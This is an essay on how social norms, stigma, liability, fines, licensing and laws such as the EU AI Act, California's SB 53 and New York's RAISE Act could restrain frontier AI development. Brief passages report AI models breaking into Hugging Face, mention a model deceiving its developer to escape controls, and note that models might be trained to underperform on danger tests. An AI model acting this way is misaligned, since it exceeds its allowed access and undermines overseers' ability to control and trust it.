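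Bicchieri argues that most people follow social norms conditionally. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an "empirical expectation") and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a "normative expectation"). Some people also need to expect a reward or a punishment. A conditional follower who sees everyone else taking bribes will take them too, unlike someone with a firm moral rule against bribery, who would refuse whatever others did.

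A researcher may think unchecked automation is wrong and know that her colleagues agree. If she also sees all of them automating, she has the normative expectation but not the empirical one, and on Bicchieri's account she will probably keep automating too. She already has the values but lacks evidence that other people act on theirs.

These conditional preferences create an assurance game. Bicchieri's norm follower likes mutual cooperation best, but prefers mutual defection to cooperating alone.

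People often misjudge what others think. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords questioned were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people behave alike in public and each wrongly believes their private doubts are unusual. If AI researchers similarly misjudge their colleagues, an anonymous survey or an open letter could change their behaviour without changing their own views. It could also backfire if it showed that fewer colleagues share their doubts than they had hoped.

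Bicchieri suspects that norms about hidden behaviour can persist after they lose support, because nobody sees how many people break them, and then decay quickly once the number becomes known. A norm against secret training runs could collapse this way after a single leak.

People can also avoid situations in which a norm would apply. The Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers whom Bicchieri discusses, repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay. Similarly, a developer can avoid a norm against building "superintelligence" by defining its system as only a research assistant.

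### How one missing person can stop a cascade

People differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number or share a person's threshold. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

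His best-known example also applies to a lab. Suppose 100 researchers are each deciding whether to refuse to work on unchecked automation. One will refuse alone, another will refuse once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. The first refusal triggers the second, those two trigger the third, and eventually all 100 refuse. Now replace the researcher who was waiting for one refusal with someone who is waiting for two. The first researcher still refuses, but nobody else does, because everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals. An outsider would see everyone refuse in the first lab and only one person refuse in the second, even though opinions in the two labs are almost identical.

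Silence in a lab is poor evidence that its staff are content. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme case of a group in which everyone will act as soon as one other person does. Everyone is keen to act, but nobody starts. A campaign to make them keener would achieve nothing unless it made at least one person willing to go first.

In Granovetter's model, if a share *r* of the group has acted so far, the share acting in the next round is F(*r*), the proportion of people whose thresholds are at or below *r*. The cascade stops when F(*r*) = *r*. In another invented lab of 100, 5 researchers would refuse alone, 10 would refuse once 5 others had, 15 once 20 had, and 70 once 30 had. Refusals rise from 5 to 15 and stop. Suppose a law protecting staff who refuse dangerous work then persuades five of those waiting for 20 refusals to refuse once 15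 others have. Refusals now rise to 20, then 30, then 100. The law restarts the cascade by making five people willing to refuse sooner, without making anyone think worse of automation.

Real people's thresholds are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people sometimes acted before reaching their threshold or failed to act after passing it, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. This randomness made the outcome more predictable, because somebody eventually acted early and brought others to their thresholds. The effect grew with the size of the group, so a single missing person is more likely to stop a revolt in a small team than across a whole industry.

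A norm can spread by example only if people can see what others are doing. A researcher who quietly asks for a transfer influences nobody, and AI companies keep much of their work confidential. A joint public statement, such as the one employees of AI companies issued in 2026, shows many people at once how many others would support them.

### How large a committed minority must be

Before 2018, estimates of the minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 10% to 40% of a group, and came from mathematical models and observation. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired group members at random, showed both players in a pair the same picture of a face, and had each type a name for it. Players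 earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not, and saw only their own choice and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different one.

In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the members. They won a few converts, who later went back to the old name, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, between 72% and 100% of the other players switched when the confederates made up 25–27% of the members, and all of them switched when the confederates made up 31%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

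A quarter of a group can change the norm for the other three quarters because people judge what is normal from a limited number of recent encounters. Centola and colleagues modelled players who remember about twelve partners and choose the name that has worked best with them. If 15% of partners use the new name, a player has a 0.07% chance of meeting it in at least seven of twelve rounds. At 25%, the chance is 1.4%. Players who switch make the new name more common, and by the time 35% of partners use it, the chance has reached 8.5%. If the minority is smaller than a quarter, players who switch meet the old name again and return to it before enough others join them.

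The researchers do not regard 25% as universal. The threshold depends on how much people remember, and in their simulations a minority had to be slightly larger to replace the old convention when people were attached to it.

A more serious obstacle to applying the result to AI is that players in the naming game had no reason to care which name won. Matching earned the same reward under either name, so once most of a group had switched, the others gained by following. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a lab still does better by racing even after its rival starts to hold back. Bicchieri draws the same distinction between conventions, which help people coordinate, and social norms, which require them to give something up. A committed minority could tip a race toward restraint only after conscience, stigma or penalties had turned it into an assurance game, in which each lab does better by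 holding back if the others do.

The experiment is most useful as a guide to professional habits that require little sacrifice to change. Researchers copy one another in deciding which safety tests to run before a release and which projects to boast about, and a determined quarter of a field could plausibly change such customs. The experiment is a weaker guide to whether people would give up jobs at frontier developers, which is a much larger sacrifice than changing the name they use for a face.

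### What people say and what they do

The Statement on Superintelligence is the broadest public attempt so far to establish a norm against building very powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against AI dangers, launched it on October 22, 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described superintelligence as a hypothetical stage at which AI outperforms the best human minds.

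AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the newsletter later counted over 50,000. The institute's announcement, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories. It also lists Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, who rarely support the same political causes.

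But the statement calls for a ban without committing signatories to give up anything themselves, such as a job, an investment or a product. In Bicchieri's terms, it shows developers what many people think they ought to do, but gives them no reason to believe that other developers will do it. The same institute's March 2023 letter called for a six-month halt to AI training, and Semafor noted that Silicon Valley did not heed it.

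Opinion polls show wide support for slower AI development. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

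The last figure is important because new norms have to compete with older ones. Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and some investors describe faster AI development as a moral duty. The survey suggests that the public is less persuaded by the argument about China than Trump is.

Respondents did not have to choose between these goals or say what they would give up for them. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still use it every day. The survey measures how many people might welcome a norm of restraint, which is useful to campaigners. But disapproval in a poll does not hurt a developer deciding whether to automate its research unless people also refuse to work for the developer, fund it, buy from it or vote for politicians who protect it.

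### Withholding work, money, custom and votes

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI development more than even severe regulation. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to outrage a public that had grown up with films about dangerous machines. Once people saw AI development as evil, he argued, they would also see anyone who worked on it or helped with it as tainted. Skilled workers would leave, investors would sell, suppliers would refuse contracts, and legislators would find it easier to pass restrictions. Miller wanted the campaign to stay peaceful, partly because activists would lose their moral advantage if they used violence.

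He thought AI researchers would be unusually sensitive to stigma because they were used to admiration, had little practice coping with hostility, and could find good jobs in cybersecurity or computer games. Stigma might also help enforce a law, because friends and colleagues would report a project they thought was evil.

A milder proposal is for the research community to disapprove of massive scaling, meaning the training of ever larger models with little regard for safety. Researchers would steer newcomers away from an offending lab, stop collaborating with it and withhold their practical know-how from it. The advantage is that a norm can adapt faster than a law. If a law limited the number of parameters in a model (the numerical values that training adjusts), a developer could get around it by storing each value more precisely or combining several smaller models, but colleagues would recognise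 either as evasion. The norm would help less against a developer that automated its research without training a larger model, because that would not break a norm against size.

The proposal includes a self-described wild guess that refusal by perhaps 20% of researchers at the major companies might delay very powerful AI by five years. Simple arithmetic suggests a smaller effect. If all researchers were equally productive and nobody replaced those who left, losing a fifth of them would stretch a four-year project to five years. A five-year delay would require a project that was going to take twenty years, or refusers who were much harder to replace than their colleagues. Refusal by a few people with rare skills could therefore matter more than refusal by a larger number of ordinary staff.

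Investors are fewer than customers and can act faster. Miller expected funds with ethical rules to treat AI as they treat tobacco or weapons, and large companies to sell or close AI units that damaged the rest of their business. The threat of sale or closure is weaker against a company whose whole business is AI. Disapproving shareholders can also sell only if someone else buys. Miller conceded that a few investors would see a bargain, but thought they would suffer large losses if the stigma lasted. Even if those investors avoided losses, a lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money for its next model. Ethical investors therefore have the most influence when a developer needs new capital and few others will provide it.

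Customers have a harder time acting together. In a debate with Miller, a critic argued that boycotting the large technology companies would work better than shunning their engineers, who mostly socialise with other people in the industry. Miller answered that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly abandon their email accounts and operating systems. Both objections are sound, because an engineer whose friends all work in AI hardly notices a stranger's contempt, and a customer who leaves alone bears all the inconvenience but barely affects the company's revenue. Business customers are more likely to put pressure on these companies, because there are fewer of them and each one spends more.

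Voters can ask for a law that binds every developer, even unscrupulous ones, and they do not have to change their own habits to do so. So far, neither major party is the obvious choice for voters who want such a law. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Voters can also oppose data centres near them, which became a prominent issue in major races before the 2026 midterm elections. Blocking a data centre restricts the computing power available to developers, even if its opponents care more about their town than about losing control of AI.

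### Can stigma outweigh the money?

Pornography and gambling have carried some stigma for generations but still make a lot of money. Critics of Miller conclude that weak stigma barely hinders a profitable industry, and that slowing AI would require revulsion close to what people feel about incest. Miller replied that pornography needs only a few people and some cheap equipment, while advanced AI needs large investments, skilled teams and computing services. Anyone who controls one of these can refuse to supply it.

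He is right about the number of suppliers, but the same wealth lets developers overcome people's reluctance by paying them more. If researchers' pay were a tenth of a developer's costs, doubling every salary to compensate for the stigma would raise total costs by only 10%. A company expecting a decisive lead would probably pay that. A refusal by chip makers or major lenders would be harder to overcome, since a developer cannot replace them just by offering individuals more money.

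Stigma also affects people unequally. The researchers who care most about safety are the most likely to leave, and those who stay may care less. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers want stricter checks and 20 of them resign in protest. Support among the remaining researchers falls from 30% to 12.5%. In Centola and colleagues' experiment, a minority of 30% was large enough to overturn a convention, but one of 12.5% was not. A lab differs from the naming game used in that experiment, but the example shows how resignations can weaken a norm inside the organisation where it matters most.

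Supporters of a norm against scaling argue that slowing careful labs also slows reckless ones, because labs learn from one another. The size of this effect depends on how much labs share, and a reckless lab can hire the people and win the customers that a careful one gives up. Resignations can put pressure on a company when they make it harder to recruit, and people who leave can speak more freely. Researchers could keep more of their influence than by resigning if they pledged to refuse a particular kind of work once a stated number of colleagues had made the same pledge. Nobody would have to be the first to refuse, and they could defend the norm from inside the lab.

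Polarisation could damage the norm more than resignations could. If restraint became associated with one party, supporters of the other might admire developers for defying the norm, like the flag burners in Baum's example. The 22-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC survey suggests that opinion is already dividing along party lines, although a majority of both still think AI is moving too fast.

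A narrower stigma might slow the process. Some people who share Miller's fears objected to condemning everyone associated with advanced AI, because that would include researchers trying to make it safe. Miller largely agreed, and did not object to engineers who build self-driving cars or other specialised systems. Condemning only those who build the most dangerous systems leaves fewer people with a reason to defend them. It also makes the norm clearer, and Finnemore and Sikkink associate clarity with success.

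The newest objection is that workers' refusals may no longer matter much, because AI now does a large share of the research. OpenAI has 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so humans supply about a quarter of the total. If a fifth of them refused and the agents carried on, the company would lose about 5% of its research effort, instead of the 20% it would lose if humans did all the work. Treating an agent's workday as equal to a person's is crude, but a developer clearly depends less on any one researcher's consent as it automates more of its research. Agents still need computing power, so investors and chip suppliers keep their influence for longer than the staff do.

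People who check the agents' work are an exception for now. Anthropic has described human review as a bottleneck, so if a fifth of the reviewers refused, a company that insisted on reviewing everything might have to slow down by a fifth. But a company in a hurry could review less or hand the reviewing to another AI system, in which case the refusal would make its research more dangerous without slowing it.

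## How can rules make dangerous AI development unprofitable?

A developer that automates its research can do without staff who object, but it still has to pay fines and damages. Lawmakers can choose among seven main instruments, which take effect at different times and change different terms of the decision rule that a developer proceeds if G + F > N + H + (p × L).

| Instrument | Main effect on the developer's decision | When it takes effect |
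|---|---|---|
| Liability | Raises p × L by making the developer pay for harm it causes | After the harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Lowers G by adding a premium that depends on the risk | Before any harm |
| Fines | Raise p × L by punishing a breach of a rule, harmful or not | After the breach |
| Taxes on risky activity | Lower G by charging for each unit of the activity | During the activity |
| Licences | Withhold G until the developer has shown that its safeguards work | Before the activity |
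| Speed limits | Lower F, because rivals cannot pull ahead by hurrying | During development |
| Prohibition | Removes G, threatens a large L, and lowers F if it binds rivals too | Before the activity |

### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a project would earn a developer $50 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so a developer that was liable for all of it would expect to lose $50 billion and would drop the project. Liability also doesn't require officials to estimate the risk in advance. The developer has a strong reason to study the risk, because it would have to pay for the harm.

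But no company can pay $10 trillion. If everything the developer owns is worth only $1 trillion, it expects to pay $10 billion and proceeds. Other people bear the remaining $90 billion of expected harm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can order a company to pay more than it has, but nobody can collect the excess.

The same limit discourages precautions. Suppose that safety work costing $20 billion would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%. Expected harm would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion, so the work is worth $90 billion to society. But the developer's expected payment would fall only from $10 billion to $1 billion, so it would be spending $20 billion to save $9 billion.

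| Developer's choice | Expected profit if it pays for all harm | Expected profit if it can lose only $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed without the safety work | −$50 billion | $40 billion |
| Proceed with the safety work | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Drop the project | 0 | 0 |

Full liability makes the developer do the safety work if it is available and drop the project if it isn't. Under limited liability, the dangerous version is the most profitable choice. The safety work would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2.2 trillion to lose.

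In practice, liability would probably be weaker than this, because victims have to find out whose model did the damage and prove it in court. If half of such claims failed, the developer's expected payment would drop from $10 billion to $5 billion. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be no courts left to hear claims.

### Charging for danger before a catastrophe

A law could require the developer to insure against harm it could not pay for. The policy would not have to cover the full $10 trillion. With $1.5 trillion of cover on top of the developer's own $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $15 billion without the safety work and $1.5 billion with it. The developer would save $13.5 billion on the premium and $9 billion on its own expected payments. Together, these savings exceed the cost of the safety work.

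However, an insurer that promised $1.5 trillion would need to have that much money, or it would be judgment-proof too. It would also have to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones without data from past catastrophes. If it charged them all the same premium, the safety work would save the developer only the $9 billion in expected payments, which is less than the work costs.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes collecting the money after near misses, which are accidents that did limited damage but could have been catastrophic. Courts would award punitive damages, a sum beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the larger danger. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of a near miss without the safety work and 1% with it. Punitive damages of $900 billion would add $90 billion to the developer's expected payments without the work and $9 billion with it. Doing the work would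 save the developer $90 billion in total, just as it would under full liability.

Making developers pay large damages for near misses works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. If the chance of a near miss were 5%, the damages would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the developer could not pay either. Developers would also have a strong motive to hide near misses, and a judge might balk at awarding $900 billion over an accident that cost its victims a few million.

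Regulators can act before an accident by requiring the safety work and fining any developer that skips it. Skipping it saves $20 billion and adds $9 billion in expected damages, for a net gain of $11 billion. The fine must therefore exceed $11 billion if regulators catch every offender, and $22 billion if they catch half.

A tax has to rise with the risk to have the right effect. If the tax equaled the expected harm that the developer would not otherwise pay for, the developer would owe $90 billion without the safety work and $9 billion with it, so it would do the work. A flat tax on computing power is easier to collect, but it is the same for both versions of the project. A flat tax of $30 billion would leave a profit of $10 billion on the dangerous version and a loss of $1 billion on the safer one.

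Licensing does not require the regulator to set a price, because a developer cannot start until it has put adequate safeguards in place. The regulator must still be able to judge whether safeguards are adequate and detect anyone working without a licence. A prohibition requires less judgment about individual projects. It makes most sense if no known safeguard would reduce the danger enough.

### The laws on the books

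The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines than the American state laws on frontier AI. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies must document their models and have a copyright policy. For models that pose a "systemic risk", which are mainly the most capable ones, they must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

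Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a spokesman said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". For a company with many European customers, losing that business could cost more than the fine.

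So far, the Commission has mostly asked for information, and it does not appear to have fined anyone. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

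California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, which could include the risks of automated research. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage.

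These duties give the state information it would otherwise lack, but the developer decides what its plan says. Breaking the plan is an offence, but writing a vague one may not be, so a cautious lawyer would advise the developer to promise little.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. The kind of near miss that Weil wants courts to punish can therefore go unreported. California's attorney general has still opened a formal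 investigation into the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The attorney general can sue for breaches, but the Act gives victims no right to sue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

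The maximum fines look very different next to the income of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue:

| Law | Enforceable from | Maximum fine | Fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue | Known fines by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | None |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue | None |
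| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million | Not yet in force |

The maximum Californian fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of about $50 billion takes in that much about every ten minutes. Even for the smallest company with the full SB 53 duties, it is only 0.2% of annual revenue. In the example, skipping the safety work was worth $11 billion to the developer, which equals the maximum Californian fine for 11,000 violations. The European fine would reach $11 billion only for a company with a turnover of about $370 billion.

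Both states considered higher penalties. California lawmakers cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York reduced its maximum fines by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have limited penalties to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

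SB 53 is meant to do more than deter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Because disclosures can also turn customers, staff or investors against a company, SB 53 probably raises the norm cost more than it raises p × L.

### Amodei's five principles

By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that disclosure was not enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported the state laws but called on governments to do more. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted AI models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do, with an agency able to block or withdraw dangerous ones.

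Amodei extended this to models that a company never sells. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, set out in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
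2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block releases, training and internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for example by making developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
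5. The law would control how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use matters most for automated research. A fine for releasing an unsafe product does not affect a developer that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says that the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train. He adds that Amodei would keep companies liable even if they complied, so a court could still hold them responsible for harm that the testers missed.

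The speed limit acts on F. If every developer must wait, a developer that spends the time checking its new model does not fall behind. According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own. Amodei said in his announcement that this wait could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

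Waiting periods have more effect as research gets faster. Suppose each new model helps its developer build a better one in 60 days, or about six generations a year. A 90-day wait would reduce that to between two and three. If automation later cut the building time to 10 days, a developer could produce 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. These figures assume that research stops during the wait, but a developer could continue research using its older models. The rule would also need a test for when a new model is "much more capable" than the last.

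### Computing caps and prohibition

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes firmer limits. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he separates development that governments should prohibit, chiefly runaway progress to superintelligence, from powerful AI that they should manage. He would cap the computing power anyone can use to train or run a model. He would also make developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

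Liability and the cap each make up for the other's weaknesses. Liability gives developers a reason to avoid the most dangerous designs below the cap, where they might be able to pay for the harm. The cap guards against disasters too large for any company to pay for.

Aguirre chose computing power as the point of control because officials can count it, and because advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Manufacturers could also build the rules into the chips. A chip could report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop after a certain amount of computing until a regulator renewed its permission. This is Lessig's regulation by architecture. It reduces the need for harsh penalties, because a developer's chips would not work without permission.

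In September, Amodei considered limits on computing power for research, but he now prefers capability thresholds, according to Parekh. Under such thresholds, an agency would block a model that reached a dangerous level of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match. A developer could then move faster by making its models safer, which it could not do under a computing cap. But counting computing operations is much easier than measuring dangerous abilities, and a developer might train a model to do badly on tests of those abilities.

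Caps also weaken as training methods improve. If training efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years. A regulator would have to halve the cap each year to hold capabilities steady, and would need to know how efficient the companies' secret methods were.

Other campaigners want an outright ban. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

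Much of this disagreement concerns what safety work can achieve. If $20 billion of safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, a licence that requires it is better than a ban, because the project then produces more than it puts at risk. If nobody knows how to cut the chance below 1%, an honest regulator would refuse every application, and the licence would in practice be a ban. Supporters of prohibition also doubt that a regulator would keep refusing under pressure from an industry with so much to gain. A ban removes the case-by-case decisions that the industry could influence, but only if lawmakers can define the forbidden systems clearly enough for courts to recognise them.

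### Unknown risks and lost benefits

The 1% risk in the example is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure. This matters because the right decision changes at 0.5%. Below that, the expected harm is less than the $50 billion the project earns, even without any safety work. An official who thought the risk was 0.1% would allow a project that should stop if the risk was actually 1%.

Governments face what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting with compulsory disclosure, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is sensible as long as clear evidence of danger arrives before a catastrophe does; otherwise, disclosure comes too late to prevent it.

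Uncertainty about the risk causes the most trouble for taxes and insurance, because an official or an insurer has to put a price on that risk. A licence can instead require the developer to show that its safeguards work before going ahead, so uncertainty delays the project. Liability does not require the government to estimate the risk in advance, but it relies on the developer's own estimate, and a developer with $50 billion to gain may persuade itself that the risk is small.

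Strict rules can also block projects that would do more good than harm. Suppose the project would bring the public $200 billion in benefits, such as new medicines, that the developer could not charge for. Total benefits would be $250 billion, against an expected harm of $100 billion. Without safety work to reduce the risk, full liability would stop the project, because the developer would expect to pay $100 billion for harm but receive only $50 billion of the benefits. Subsidies for valuable uses could correct this.

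The objection is weaker if the safety work is available. The developer would then go ahead under full liability and expect a profit of $20 billion, and the public would get its medicines at a tenth of the risk. A waiting period would only postpone the benefits, although patients who died in the meantime would never receive them. The comparison also assumes that people can recover from the harm. A catastrophe that ended civilisation would also end all the later benefits of AI, so $10 trillion would greatly understate the loss.

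### Capture, relocation and delay

A regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Limits that slow every company equally would tend to keep the leader ahead.

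Amodei also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single defecting company could endanger the public. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small competitors much. But large companies would still know far more than the officials writing the tests. A government that relied on licensed private testers would also have to stop developers from choosing the most lenient ones.

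Industry influence over legislation has so far weakened the rules. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), SB 53 lost its liability provisions after technology companies lobbied. Regulatory capture is therefore a reason to distrust rules designed by industry, but it is a poor argument for having no rules, since much of the industry has lobbied for weak ones.

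Developers might also move to avoid the rules. Aguirre concedes that a company can usually get around a local ban by relocating, so he wants international agreement on prohibited development. Rules that apply to sales are harder to escape. The EU's rules cover foreign companies that supply its market, so a developer that moved its laboratory would still have to comply or give up its European customers. Such rules work less well for a model that the developer uses only for its own research. Controls built into chips would stay with the chips wherever they went, provided that chipmakers complied. Amodei would combine domestic rules with strict export controls to keep China from catching up while American developers slow down.

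Legislatures are often slower than the technology. Amodei complained in June that legislation "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The EU could not enforce its duties on developers until a year after imposing them, and New York's law will take effect nine months after its final signature. By comparison, Anthropic's jump in automated research took five months.

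The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. The Democrats would then need Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of inaction.

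States can act without waiting for Congress, and Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that they may have a moral duty to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes several bills that California legislators introduced on December 7, 2026. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for research. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, endorsed SB 27 but said he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly.

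A legislature can save time later by letting an agency adjust the limits. SB 27 would let the government adjust them as conditions change, while SB 53 only requires a state department to recommend updated definitions each year. An agency with that power could respond in weeks to a model that a legislature would take a year to debate. But it would need enough experts to evaluate the model, and AI companies are competing to hire the same people.

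## What restrained other powerful or profitable technologies?

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to judge how well they restrain developers, but efforts to restrain other technologies have a longer record. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and most have given up biological ones. Scientists have mostly refused to edit the genes of future children, and industry has almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Several of the biologists best placed to build organisms from mirror-image molecules have decided not to try.

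To compare these cases with AI, it helps to ask how much people gave up, who could have gone ahead anyway, whether anyone would have noticed, and whether people held back because they were unwilling to proceed or because something had changed their incentives.

| Technology | Gain forgone | Who could break ranks | Could others see a breach? | What did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (use in war) | Sometimes a military advantage | Nuclear-armed governments, nine today | Yes, at once | Disputed: fear of retaliation, a taboo, or both |
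| Biological weapons | Small for states with nuclear weapons | Any state with capable laboratories | Rarely | Low military value; the norm did not stop the Soviet Union |
| Heritable genome editing | Small for medicine, larger for a pioneer's fame | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Usually only if someone talks | Professional condemnation, backed by law |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Moderate, and smaller once substitutes existed | Chemical producers in many countries | Yes, by measuring the air | Trade bans, payments and substitutes |
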